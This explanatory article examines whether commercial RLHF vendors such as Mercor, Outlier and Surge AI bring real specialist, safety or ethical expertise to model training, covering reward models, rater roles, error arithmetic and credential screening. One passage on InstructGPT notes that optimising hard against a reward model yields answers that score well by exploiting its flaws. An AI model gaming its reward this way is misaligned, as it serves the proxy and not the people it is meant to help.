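# Whether commercial RLHF vendors bring expertise in safety, ethics or specialist fields to model training

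## How human judgement enters training and who supplies it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model towards answers that people judged better. AI developers use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After that stage alone, it can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows a model at this stage continuing a line about who was US president in 2006. The model produces the right name, followed by scraps of old web pages. A model that has gone through the later stages of training gives the president's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

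Human judgement enters mostly in those later stages, and developers buy much of it from vendors, which are companies that recruit, manage and pay people to produce training or evaluation data. A rater is anyone who judges, ranks, corrects or writes model answers. According to Lodoen and Orchard's *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raters are typically crowdworkers. Vendors increasingly advertise professionals, however. One vendor, Mercor, has contractors in medicine, law and finance, and also in comedy and wine, according to Gold's CNN report *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (2026). An analyst at the data firm PitchBook told Gold that the whole trade was worth at least $17 billion. Whether the raters' expertise reaches the model depends on what happens to their judgements after they hand them in.

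### From one judgement to a model's behaviour

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what is still the best-documented case, OpenAI's InstructGPT model. It is old for the field, and developers have since added a lot around it, but Lambert treats its three training stages as the canonical recipe.

The process starts with prompts, the requests that a model has to answer. OpenAI took most of them from customers who were trying out its earlier models, and its contractors wrote the rest. For about 13,000 prompts, the contractors also wrote the answer they wanted, and the model learned to imitate those answers. For about 33,000 others, the model produced four to nine answers and a contractor ranked them, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. Records of which answer a person judged better are called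 preference data.

Much of the detail in raters' judgements is lost at this point. Some early projects let raters mark how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale but, as Lambert notes, reduced these ratings to a plain choice before training on them. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same practice, in which one answer becomes "chosen" and the other "rejected". The record may be the same whether a rater found one answer slightly better phrased or thought the other could kill somebody.

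The developer then trains a reward model on the preference data. This is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for pairwise comparisons, connects those numbers to people's choices. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of answers A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

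$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 0.5.

Suppose a patient who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot about a painkiller. Answer A is long and warm but omits the risk of bleeding. Answer B is shorter and a bit curt but mentions the risk. A cardiologist working for a vendor picks B. The reward model currently scores A at 2 and B at 1, so it gives her choice a probability of $1/(1+e^{1})$, about 0.27. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability (here about 1.31), which raises B's score and lowers A's. If enough comparisons like this swap the two scores, the probability of her choice rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so it would be the same if A scored 101 and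 B scored 102.

The formula has no term for who made the choice. Unless the developer adds a weight, a choice counts the same whether the cardiologist or a student made it, and whether it was right or mistaken. The chosen answer is also not necessarily correct. Lambert points out that both answers in a pair may be wrong, in which case the rater can only pick the less bad one.

Raters take no part in the last stage. The main model writes answers to fresh prompts (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, and optimising hard against it will produce answers that score well because of its flaws. The cardiologist never sees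 these answers. Her judgement affects answers about other drugs only through whatever pattern the reward model picked up from her choice and thousands of others, which might be "mention dangerous interactions" or "keep it short". Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the main model on the rated pairs themselves, but the human input is the same.

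Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, agreed at about the same rate. This is good evidence that ordinary raters' preferences can change a model, but not that specialist knowledge can, because OpenAI did not select its contractors for specialist knowledge.

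### What vendors sell besides comparisons

Vendors also sell model answers written by people, like the 13,000 used in the first stage of InstructGPT's training, but demand for these has shrunk. Lambert thinks strong models now write better training answers than most people can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. He finds the choice between people and models less clear-cut for comparisons. A human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a leading model's judgement costs less than a cent, yet developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The price gap partly explains why vendors have turned to professionals, since they have little to gain from selling judgements that a model can make for a hundredth of the price.

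Rubrics have grown more important. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or program uses to score an answer. Lambert gives an example for a museum curator's request for five mysterious artefacts to exhibit. One criterion, tagged as a hard rule, is that the answer contains exactly five artefacts, and another, tagged as a principle, is that the language stimulates curiosity. Other schemes give each criterion a weight from 1 to 5 and subtract a point or two for common mistakes. Once a specialist has written their judgement into a rubric, a language model can use it to check thousands of answers.

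A computer can test whether a piece of code runs, and a model can learn from that by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers pay professionals to write one, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). The article follows Katya, a former journalist whom Mercor put on a project with several hundred others. They wrote prompts that a user might send, then ideal answers, then detailed criteria for what made those answers ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers later reviewed the result. Gold describes physicians and other experts at Mercor grading answers with rubrics that they had drawn up with colleagues in their field. But a rubric isn't proof that a professional wrote it, because researchers also get language models to write rubrics on their own, using instructions that Lambert reprints.

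Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly to find its faults. Ouyang and colleagues proposed a version for later work, in which raters would look for the model's worst behaviour and the developer would add the labelled results to the training data. According to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a report in the Swedish business publication Dagens PS, Mercor's experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make the model fail, and then correct its answer. Both methods are adversarial, but finding a question about cardiology that a model can't answer does not show that a person can also get it to help with a poisoning.

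Finally, vendors sell evaluations, in which people write test questions or grade answers to measure a model. According to Lambert, models now do much of the grading here too, but the questions and reference answers still need human work. An evaluation changes a model only if the developer acts on the result. A vendor's statement that doctors "worked on" a model could refer to training or to testing, which support different conclusions.

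### Who does the work

Crowdworkers take short tasks on a platform and mostly act as lay raters, meaning they have no special training in the subject of the answers they rate. Trained generalists are also lay raters, but they have passed screening and received training in the rating work. The standard example is the group of about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. They had passed a test of how well they recognised and handled sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers. OpenAI gave them training, long instructions and a shared chat room for questions, and generally told them to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. Skipping these items is sensible, but it leaves gaps in the data on difficult subjects.

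A specialist rater has training or professional experience in the subject of the answer. Some specialists, such as mathematicians and screenwriters, have no licence, but physicians and lawyers do, and an outsider can in principle look it up. Alice Chiao, the physician in Gold's report, used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks the model questions based on cases from her practice, worded as a patient would and as a doctor would, and rewrites answers she considers misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Dagens PS, using pay data that Mercor itself compiled, gives rates of $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for licensed professions. The difference reflects how much buyers value the credential, but it doesn't measure how much better the judgements are.

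Red-teamers are harder to classify because they qualify by being good at breaking models, and they may have a degree in computer security or no degree at all. The developer's own researchers and policy staff decide what the model should do, and some of their decisions are public. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and Anthropic trains Claude with a "constitution", a list of written principles that a language model applies when it compares answers.

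The same person can move between these roles from one week to the next. After Mercor's client cancelled Katya's first project, her next assignment was to grade chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English, and grading them hardly drew on her background in journalism. The number of professionals a vendor has signed up is therefore a poor guide to how many hours of professional judgement a model received.

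### Who writes the instructions and who may overrule a rater

According to Lambert, the developer and vendor usually settle the contract first and then agree on instructions, often in a detailed document with many corner cases and priorities. The data then arrives in weekly batches, over six weeks in his example of a small contract worth about half a million dollars. The developer uses the first batches to refine the instructions and expects to discard more of the data in them than in later ones.

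The developer has the last word. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the instructions and ruled on the edge cases, and they concede that the model is by proxy aligned to their own preferences. Their instructions decided much of how contractors were to treat harm and hedging, whatever the contractors themselves thought. When producing training data, contractors were to put helpfulness to the user first, even if a request was potentially harmful. In the final evaluation, they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The instructions also told them to reward answers that admit uncertainty, which the researchers suspect is partly why the model hedged on simple questions.

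How much of a problem this is depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosopher's analysis, distinguishes three. A rater may extend the designers' judgement to cases they have no time for, and they can then overrule her whenever they disagree. She may provide evidence about some fact, in which case her credentials matter and it would be irrational for the designers to ignore her. Or she may belong to a representative group with some authority over how the system behaves, and the group's verdict then binds the designers even if they think it is mistaken.

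Coyne's distinction matters most for quality control. Vendors and developers often test raters with gold questions, which are tasks with a known correct answer mixed in with the rest. Coyne observes that when the designers supply the answers, the test measures conformity to the designers. That suits a generalist applying company policy, but if the cardiologist knows more about blood thinners than the person who wrote the gold answer, her better answer is marked wrong. Inter-rater agreement, the extent to which raters give the same judgement on the same item, makes sense for matters of fact but can penalise raters who honestly disagree about values.

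Time limits also constrain raters. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert says that a client sharply cut the minutes allowed per task and that work that ran over was no longer paid. This is one worker's account, but raters who aren't paid for the extra time it takes to check claims will not check many of them.

### Four links from credential to model

The claim that vendors bring expertise to training is really a chain of four claims, and each can fail while the others hold:

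1. The person holds the credential. The cardiologist is a cardiologist, and it is she who does the rating, rather than somebody using her account.
2. The person judges this task well. She spots the missing warning in answer A, which takes more than knowing cardiology; she also has to read a fluent, friendly text with suspicion.
3. The instructions and the time allowed let that judgement count. If the guidelines favour warmth, or if she has ninety seconds, she may pick A or fail to notice the gap.
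4. The judgement survives training and shows in the model. Her choice has to shift the reward model in the right direction, and the finished chatbot has to warn the next patient, who will phrase the question differently.

A vendor can document the first link fairly easily. The fourth link is the one a patient cares about, and only the developer can observe it directly.

The chain also differs with the kind of expertise. Specialist knowledge is knowledge of the subject, such as whether a particular painkiller is dangerous with a particular blood thinner. Safety expertise concerns how a model can cause or assist harm and how to prevent it, for example how the model should respond when the person asking about the drug seems to want a lethal dose. Ethical expertise, if it exists, would be skill in judging what ought to be done when values conflict, for example when a patient who understands the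 risks refuses the drug and wants help explaining that to her family. A cardiologist's licence is decent evidence of specialist knowledge but much weaker evidence of safety or ethical expertise.

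## When a rater's expertise can matter in theory

A cardiologist's knowledge can help a developer find out something about cardiology, but it gives her no advantage over other raters in predicting how the developer's own staff would judge an answer or what most users find rude. Even when her knowledge is relevant, a large enough group of lay raters might produce the same result for less money if their mistakes cancel out.

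### What raters are for

Coyne's three roles for a rater are extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence and exercising authority. The evidence can be about a fact, such as whether a dose is toxic, or about what a community believes, such as whether a word is offensive. His recommendations differ a lot between these roles:

| Role | Whom to choose | How to check the work | How to combine judgements | Is subject expertise wanted? |
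|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Designers' own answers, or agreement among raters | One verdict per item | Usually not |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Agreement among raters | Usually one verdict per item | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | Neither of these tests | The share of raters on each side | Usually not |
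| Authority | A random, representative group | Neither of these tests | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as the default | No |

In the first role, a doctor who keeps departing from company policy for good medical reasons is a bad rater, and the developer can reasonably drop her. In the last role, selecting for expertise does damage, because the raters need to represent the public and a panel of professors doesn't. Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has any authority over a developer, but a group can have some, a bit like a small legislature, if it represents the public and the developer has agreed to respect its decisions.

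The wording of the task should also depend on what the developer wants from raters. If it wants raters to extend its own policy, it can ask which answer fits the policy best. If it wants evidence about a fact, it can ask whether the answer is true, given what the rater knows. If it wants a panel to exercise authority, it can ask whether the system should be able to produce the answer at all.

Whether the painkiller is dangerous for the patient on a blood thinner doesn't depend on anybody's opinion, so Coyne would treat raters' judgments as evidence about a fact and choose raters who know the subject. His own example is a medication dosage, which he thinks the designers understand no better than the raters do. He makes an exception for designers with special expertise, which would apply to a developer with doctors on its staff.

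Coyne thinks the offensiveness of a rude joke, by contrast, depends on a community's standards, so the developer should ask a representative sample and record the proportion who object. If 30 out of 100 raters object, a majority vote would lose that information by recording the joke as inoffensive. A professional comedian could tell the developer whether the joke is well constructed, but not whether the community finds it offensive.

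Suppose a user asks whether abortion is wrong. Coyne's nearest example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. He grants that the election question has a factual answer, but he recommends authority there because he thinks the decision to answer or refuse needs democratic input. Reasonable people persistently disagree about whether abortion is wrong, and no agreed standard settles the matter. On his account, the developer of a chatbot facing such a question can apply its own policy or let a representative panel decide, but it can't treat the raters as evidence of the right answer. An obstetrician has no special standing to decide whether the chatbot should take a side, but a good answer may well need both her knowledge of the medical risks at twelve weeks and a lawyer's knowledge of what the law in a given place allows.

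Coyne therefore recommends splitting ratings into separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and checks. One group would judge whether the medical claims are correct and another whether the tone is acceptable. This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how to weigh accuracy against tone. Coyne replies that every developer who trains on a single reward has already made that decision, usually without stating it.

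Giving the same raters several roles at once can cause problems. Coyne considers authority and extension inconsistent, because a developer can't treat raters as representatives of the public while removing the ones who disagree with its staff. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since raters can't follow both the designers' opinion and the truth when the two differ. Coyne makes an exception for designers who simply want whatever is medically correct. Extending their judgement means finding that out, so they should choose raters who know medicine. Evidence and authority can be combined, as in a jury, whose verdict people have reason to accept both because it tends to be right and because its members are a random selection of citizens.

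A developer can also mix the roles by accident. Part of OpenAI's guidance for InstructGPT told raters to ensure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that a rater who reads this won't know whether to apply company policy, her own understanding of those words or the community's. If raters choose differently, the preference data mixes answers to different questions. He suspects this is partly why raters so often disagree.

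Coyne's most serious charge is misattribution, which means publicly describing raters in one role while using them in another. Suppose a company announces that 300 physicians shaped its health chatbot, but its product staff wrote the guidelines, marked the physicians' test answers against their own, and removed anyone who deviated too often. The physicians were then applying the company's medical judgement rather than their own. But the company still gets the credibility of 300 physicians, and if the chatbot harms somebody, part of the responsibility seems to fall on the physicians. Coyne likens this to what the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham call "agency laundering".

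Whether a particular developer is guilty of this depends on how it ran the work. Coyne documents fairly mild examples, namely minor inconsistencies in how OpenAI and Anthropic selected and guided their raters in 2022. Still, the charge suggests a useful way to test any claim about expert raters, which is to ask whether the experts could have changed a decision when the developer's staff disagreed with them.

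### The arithmetic of error

Suppose a task does have an answer that specialists know better. Let $p$ be the probability that a rater who makes no mistakes would pick answer B, the curt one that mentions the risk of bleeding. It can be less than 1 because well-informed people may weigh brevity and warmth differently. A real rater reports the error-free choice with probability $q$ and reverses it otherwise. She then picks B with probability

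$$P = qp + (1-q)(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2q-1)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the same mixture as the core of Crowd-BT, a 2013 method for ranking items from crowdworkers' comparisons. The right-hand side rearranges the formula to show more clearly that mistakes pull every preference towards an even split. If $p$ is 0.9, a rater with $q = 0.85$ picks B 78% of the time, and a rater with $q = 0.65$ picks it 62% of the time. At $q = 0.5$, she picks each answer half the time, and below that her choices favour the worse answer.

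A reward model trained on enough of these choices will reproduce the percentages. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 90% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.2, a 78% preference to 1.3 and a 62% preference to 0.5. The reward model would still learn from the weaker raters that B is better, but the gap would be less than a quarter of what it should be. Collecting more labels from the same people won't help, because it only makes the estimate of 62% more precise. The developer would have to know $q$ and correct for it.

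This matters because lay raters are more reliable on some qualities than others. They can probably judge whether an answer is warm about as well as a cardiologist can. The reward model then learns their preference for warmth at nearly full strength but their preference for the warning much more weakly, and the model being trained may learn to leave out the warning to sound warmer.

Mistakes also reduce how much the developer learns from each label. The standard measure is Fisher information. Here it is the square of the rate at which $P$ changes with the reward gap, divided by $P(1-P)$. That rate is $(2q-1)\,p(1-p)$. For a close pair, where $p$ is about one half, the information comes to

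$$I \approx \frac{(2q-1)^2}{4}$$

The squared term is 0.49 for $q = 0.85$ and 0.09 for $q = 0.65$. One label from the better rater is therefore worth about 5.4 labels from the weaker one, provided the developer knows both accuracies. This ratio is larger when one answer is clearly better, and approaches 10 as $p$ approaches 1.

This puts the specialist's break-even price at roughly $109 an hour, if a generalist costs $20 an hour and both raters work at the same speed. Dagens PS reported a range of $75 to $200 for licensed professions, so a physician at the bottom of that range would be good value and one at the top would not. The result is very sensitive to the accuracies, which are only illustrations. If the lay raters were right 75% of the time, one specialist label would be worth about two of theirs, and hardly any physician would be worth the money.

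### When a crowd can replace a specialist

A developer can also show the same pair to several lay raters and take a majority vote. Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne cites in discussing how many raters to use, concerns this case. If each voter is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With eleven lay raters who are each right 65% of the time, the probability that at least six are right is

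$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.65^{k}\,0.35^{11-k} \approx 0.85$$

Eleven lay raters thus match one specialist at 85% accuracy. This is more than 5.4 because settling one particular pair is harder than training a reward model, which only requires the right pattern across thousands of pairs. Developers may therefore do better by using the extra labels on new pairs.

The theorem also implies that adding raters makes the majority less accurate when each rater is right less than half the time. Suppose answers like A, which read well but leave out a danger, mislead lay raters so often that each is right only 40% of the time. The majority of eleven would then be right about 25% of the time. With 101 lay raters, the majority would be right only about 2% of the time, and the developer would be more confident in the wrong answer.

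Both calculations assume that raters' errors are independent, meaning that one rater's mistake on a pair doesn't make another rater's mistake more likely. Many things in commercial rating work can violate this assumption. Raters share misconceptions about medicine and respond to the same fluent prose. They work from the same guidelines and may discuss hard cases in the same chat room. Several may paste the question into the same chatbot, or one person may work from several accounts.

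Shared errors can make a majority vote much less accurate even if raters' average accuracy barely changes. Suppose lay raters are right 75% of the time on seven pairs out of ten and 40% of the time on the other three, where a fluent error misleads them. Their average accuracy is about 65%. A majority vote of eleven raters is then right on only 75% of pairs, not the 85% a developer would expect from the average alone. Adding more raters eventually lowers the figure towards 70%, because the majority becomes almost certain to get the three misleading pairs wrong.

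Specialists also share errors because they learned from similar textbooks, so a second cardiologist adds less than the formula implies. The argument for hiring a cardiologist is still strongest on the misleading pairs, where no number of lay raters can replace one. On pairs where lay raters make scattered mistakes, enough of them can match a cardiologist, so the choice depends on price.

### Learning whom to trust

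Developers don't know $q$ for each rater, and one number per rater is too simple anyway, because a cardiologist may be excellent on blood thinners and ordinary on tax. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, put this into the preference formula by multiplying the reward gap by a competence $\beta$ that depends on both the rater and the pair:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta(A,B)\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

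When $\beta = 0$, the rater chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, her choices follow the rewards more closely. The training algorithm can't observe $\beta$, so it has to infer which raters are reliable on which subjects. This is the expertise problem in the paper's title.

To measure how much the choice of rater matters, they simulated four raters, each competent in a different region of a task, and trained programs to balance a pole on a cart and to make a simulated figure walk. Always picking the most competent rater for each pair being compared, instead of picking one at random, raised the average reward from 396 to 756 for the pole and from 259 to 890 for the walker. The improvement for the pole is rather uncertain because results varied so much between the five runs, but the improvement for the walker is large and clear.

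They also found that the choice of pairs matters. Some comparisons fall outside every rater's expertise, and asking the best available rater doesn't help much with those. To avoid such comparisons, they chose pairs whose two halves were similar. This raised the walker's reward further, to 950, but cut the reward for the pole to 580, possibly because similar pairs are often uninformative. A vendor faces a similar problem when a question involves both a drug and child custody, and neither its doctor nor its lawyer can judge the whole answer.

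The simulation shows what a developer could gain if it already knew who was best at what. Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the algorithm that knowledge, but they acknowledge that nobody would have it about real people and report that their first attempts to infer it were difficult. They did not test language models. Matching a cardiologist to cardiology questions by her credentials is a crude substitute for knowing $\beta$.

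Other researchers try to estimate raters' competence from the ratings themselves, without gold questions. Shejole and colleagues alternate between fitting the rewards and estimating each rater's competence. Raters whose choices fit the current rewards gain weight, and the new weights then change the rewards. They tested this on about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older, where the true ages were known. Accuracy rose only from 79.01% with equal weights to 79.21%, but the people who collected the data had already removed raters who failed gold questions, so there may have been little left to gain. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers until they made up 44% of the pool, methods that estimate competence performed far better than methods that don't. This is good evidence that such methods catch people who click at random, but much weaker evidence that they can tell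 a specialist from a decent lay rater.

*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) does something similar while training the language model itself. Its raters choose from a fixed set of labels instead of comparing two answers. The method treats each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess, and learns the proportions for each rater. On a set of Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had marked as toxic, neutral or healthy, a model trained on the majority vote was 66.6% accurate. Training on every label instead gave 70.8%, and also learning the proportions for each rater gave 73.1%. The researchers had built the pool from the 150 most and 150 least accurate workers, which makes the gain larger than it would be in an ordinary pool. On another dataset, where trained raters were all about equally good, the method made no difference.

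In simulations, the method could even pick out one rater who was right 90% of the time from two who were right 10% of the time. On a set of medical research questions, this raised the largest model's accuracy from 44% to 58%, compared with 71% for training on the true answers. But the estimates were poor with only two options, where the rater who was right 90% of the time received a competence score of 0.28. This is a serious limitation for RLHF because preference data consists mostly of choices between two answers.

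There is a deeper problem with inferring competence from agreement, which Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, state precisely. Their method gives each rater a trust value that can be positive, zero or negative, and a negative value reverses her choices. If every reward and every trust value changes sign at once, all the predicted choices stay the same:

$$(-\beta)\big((-r_A)-(-r_B)\big) = \beta\,(r_A - r_B)$$

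The ratings alone therefore can't distinguish three reliable raters and one adversary from one reliable rater and three adversaries, and the majority determines the result. With simulated raters and a reward model that started from zero, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one adversary, and the wrong direction every time with those numbers reversed.

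If the cardiologist works alongside ten lay raters who all fall for the same fluent error, their honest mistakes have the same effect on these pairs as sabotage. If most of the batch consisted of such pairs, the method would assign her a negative trust value and reverse her choices. In a more varied batch she would probably keep an unremarkable positive value, because a single number can't reflect that she is better on exactly the pairs where everyone else is wrong. Ghiasvand and colleagues' method did find a reliable rater in the minority, perhaps because their language model had already learned something about the questions and could recognise good answers. That won't help with the knowledge developers hire specialists to supply, because the model lacks it.

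*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weighting raters by how consistently they judge the same item when it reappears in different words or in a different order, rather than by how often they agree with other raters. The lone cardiologist would do well on this test, but so would a rater who always picks the longer answer.

All of these methods also treat some disagreement as error, so Coyne's distinction applies here too. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) explicitly assumes that a true preference exists behind conflicting ratings. That is reasonable for a drug interaction but not for the joke, where a low trust value may only mean that a rater belongs to a minority. Specialists, including psychiatrists, can also disagree with each other. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that people may be applying different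 criteria, so they train four reward components and combine them according to the case. Their method had the best average result in each of three groups of simulated control tasks, though it wasn't the best on every task. This approach doesn't require any rater to be wrong, but it also doesn't let the developer distinguish disagreements about values from those about a missed warning.

A developer who wants to weight raters individually needs to know which rater made which choice. Ghiasvand and colleagues note that standard practice is to merge the labels and discard this information. If a vendor delivers only the chosen and rejected answers, the developer can't give a cardiologist's choice extra weight, even if that choice cost ten times as much.

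## What vendors claim and how the claims can be checked

If a vendor charges ten times as much for a cardiologist's choice as for a student's, the developer needs some assurance that a cardiologist made it and made it well. Vendors offer many assurances on their websites, mostly large numbers and impressive job titles.

### Numbers and job titles

Surge AI names Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among its customers. Its founder announced the company in *Surge* (2020) as an improvement on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, with "an elite workforce you can trust". Contrary Research, which writes about start-ups for investors, quotes a description of that workforce as "doctors, lawyers, investment bankers, Fields Medalists, Harvard professors, and more". At most four mathematicians win a Fields Medal every four years, so medalists can't have produced many of any vendor's labels.

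In October 2025, Surge AI suggested that individuals running their own projects pay its workers 30 to 40 cents a minute, or $18 to $24 an hour. The Harvard professors presumably work on other projects, for which large customers negotiate a price. But when Surge AI described its services for language models in November 2025, it didn't say how many raters it had, what share had degrees or what its acceptance rate was, so a buyer can't tell from that description which part of the workforce it would get.

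Scale AI recruits through Outlier, a platform it owns. In April 2026, Outlier claimed more than 700,000 graduates, $500 million paid out and raters in 50 countries. By August, it claimed 900,000 "verified experts", $600 million and 52 countries. But Outlier was careless with these numbers. In April it also claimed to have helped over a million experts, and in August over nine million, on a web page that still contained instructions from its template. If 900,000 and $600 million are both right, the average expert had earned about $667 in total. That is about 13 hours of work at $50 an hour, the top rate in Outlier's job ads.

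The most useful figures on degrees are older. By January 2025, Scale AI had analysed Outlier's US contributors and found that 79% had a bachelor's degree. Of those, 22% had a master's and 8% a PhD, or about 17% and 6% of all US contributors. The group is well educated by ordinary standards, but few would count as specialists in the sense that a cardiologist does.

Mercor's figures vary with what it counts. In March 2026, it said that more than 30,000 experts in its network were together earning over $1.5 million a day. By July, it claimed over five million domain experts and $4 million a day. In November, it repeated both figures and gave an average contracted rate of $90 an hour. At that rate, $4 million a day buys about 311,000 hours of work a week. Some of Mercor's contractors work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more, according to Fortune (2026), so the money would pay for between about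 8,000 and 31,000 people. More than 99% of the five million must therefore be people who have signed up but do no work in a given week.

Other vendors started from different pools of people. Turing began by placing software developers, Handshake runs a careers network for students and graduates, Toloka grew out of a crowdwork platform at the search company Yandex, and Prolific recruits participants for academic studies. A careers network with ties to universities may be well placed to confirm a degree. A research panel is better suited to finding a representative sample, which Coyne recommends for questions that no expert can settle.

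Pay is a rough guide to whom a vendor hopes to attract. In August 2026, Outlier offered up to $50 an hour both to cardiology experts and to people who evaluate voice conversations in English. An undated Mercor advert for a *Medical Expert* offered $130 to $180. The word "expert" in a job title doesn't guarantee specialist knowledge. Mercor's advert for an *Expert Model Trainer*, also undated, offered $50 to $140 an hour to people of "various backgrounds and educational levels" with strong research skills.

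### One applicant's route through the screening

If the cardiologist applies to Mercor through LinkedIn, the company first compares her profile and résumé with the role's requirements. She wrote both herself, so at this stage Mercor is relying on claims it has not checked.

Then an AI system interviews her, usually for about 20 minutes. It asks questions specific to the role, produces a transcript and evaluates her answers. She may retake the interview up to three times, and Mercor warns applicants that hiring managers can see how many times they have retaken it. Somebody with no medical training would probably struggle to talk about blood thinners for 20 minutes, but a good medical student might manage it.

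Mercor also sets skill tests designed to resemble real projects. Most allow a single attempt and forbid AI tools, and human reviewers may look at the answers. Some applicants then do a paid trial, which Mercor says typically takes four to six hours and is reviewed by the project lead. The trial is the best evidence of skill in the process because it is long and close to the actual job. But the project lead may know less than the applicant about a specialist field such as cardiology, and the review will then mostly show whether the applicant follows instructions and writes clearly.

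Before she starts, the cardiologist photographs a government identity document and records a short selfie video, and she usually must repeat this for each new offer. These checks make it hard to join a project under somebody else's name, but they don't show who does the work afterwards.

A buyer would expect Mercor's background check to confirm a doctor's medical licence. Mercor's *Background Check*, a guide for applicants from November 2026, says the company verifies identity, credentials and criminal history. Its *ID Verification*, from the same month, says the background check covers employment and education. But the checks Mercor lists are for criminal records, regulatory sanctions, lawsuits, watchlists and bad press, and none of them confirms a degree, a previous job or a licence. The closest is a search of professional disciplinary databases, which Mercor mentions for roles in finance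 and law. Such a search can find a lawyer whom the bar has disciplined, but it would not reveal that somebody was never a lawyer.

| Step | Does it verify the credential? | Does it verify skill at the task? |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile and résumé | No, the applicant wrote them | No |
| AI interview | Only indirectly, through subject knowledge | Partly |
| Skill test | No | Yes, if it resembles the project |
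| Paid trial | No | Yes, as far as the reviewer can judge |
| Identity check | No, it confirms only who she is | No |
| Background check | Mercor lists no check of degrees or licences | No |
| Project training | No | Only if it ends in a test |

Outlier's process is similar but shorter. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, from December 2026, setting up an account, choosing fields, proving one's identity and passing a skill screening takes 30 to 90 minutes. Outlier compares each résumé with the minimum requirements for the field, and each project then adds its own guidelines and assessment tasks. Some projects require no degree. Outlier does not mention contacting universities or licensing boards, so "verified experts" may mean only people who have shown an identity document and passed a test.

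Both companies may do more for particular projects than they publicise, and buyers can check this cheaply. If a tenth of the supposed physicians on a project had no licence, an auditor who looked up 30 of them at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one who was unlicensed. The audit is worth doing because screening sometimes fails, as workers and reporters have described. Still, for most rating work the skill test matters more than the licence, because a retired doctor with a lapsed licence may be an excellent rater, while a practising doctor may be too rushed to read carefully.

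### Safety, ethics and the vendors' research

In November 2025, Surge AI listed "Alignment and Safety" among its applications, alongside summarisation and copywriting. Its engineering lead used to run machine learning for Twitter's integrity team, its product lead ran integrity teams at Facebook, and its machine-learning lead worked on trust and safety at Airbnb. They probably know a good deal about how people abuse online services, which helps in designing a project on harmful requests. But they run the company, and their experience doesn't show that the people who rate the answers have similar expertise.

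Scale AI's research group, the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, ranks models and studies how to break them. The lab has safety expertise, but a published paper on breaking models doesn't show that it wrote the guidelines or checked the labels for a customer's project. A buyer who wants the lab's involvement can require it in the contract.

Mercor's research mainly measures what models can do. Its paper *A benchmark map of the US economy* (2026) matched 29 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, against 18,797 tasks that make up American jobs. The benchmarks covered 924 of the tasks, and only 12 of 89 occupations among healthcare practitioners. A language model did the matching, and the researchers compared its work with human experts' on Mercor's own benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge the method's limits, including that an incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage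 look too low. But knowing how good the existing benchmarks for nursing are does little to help a buyer judge the quality of the labels that Mercor's nurses produce.

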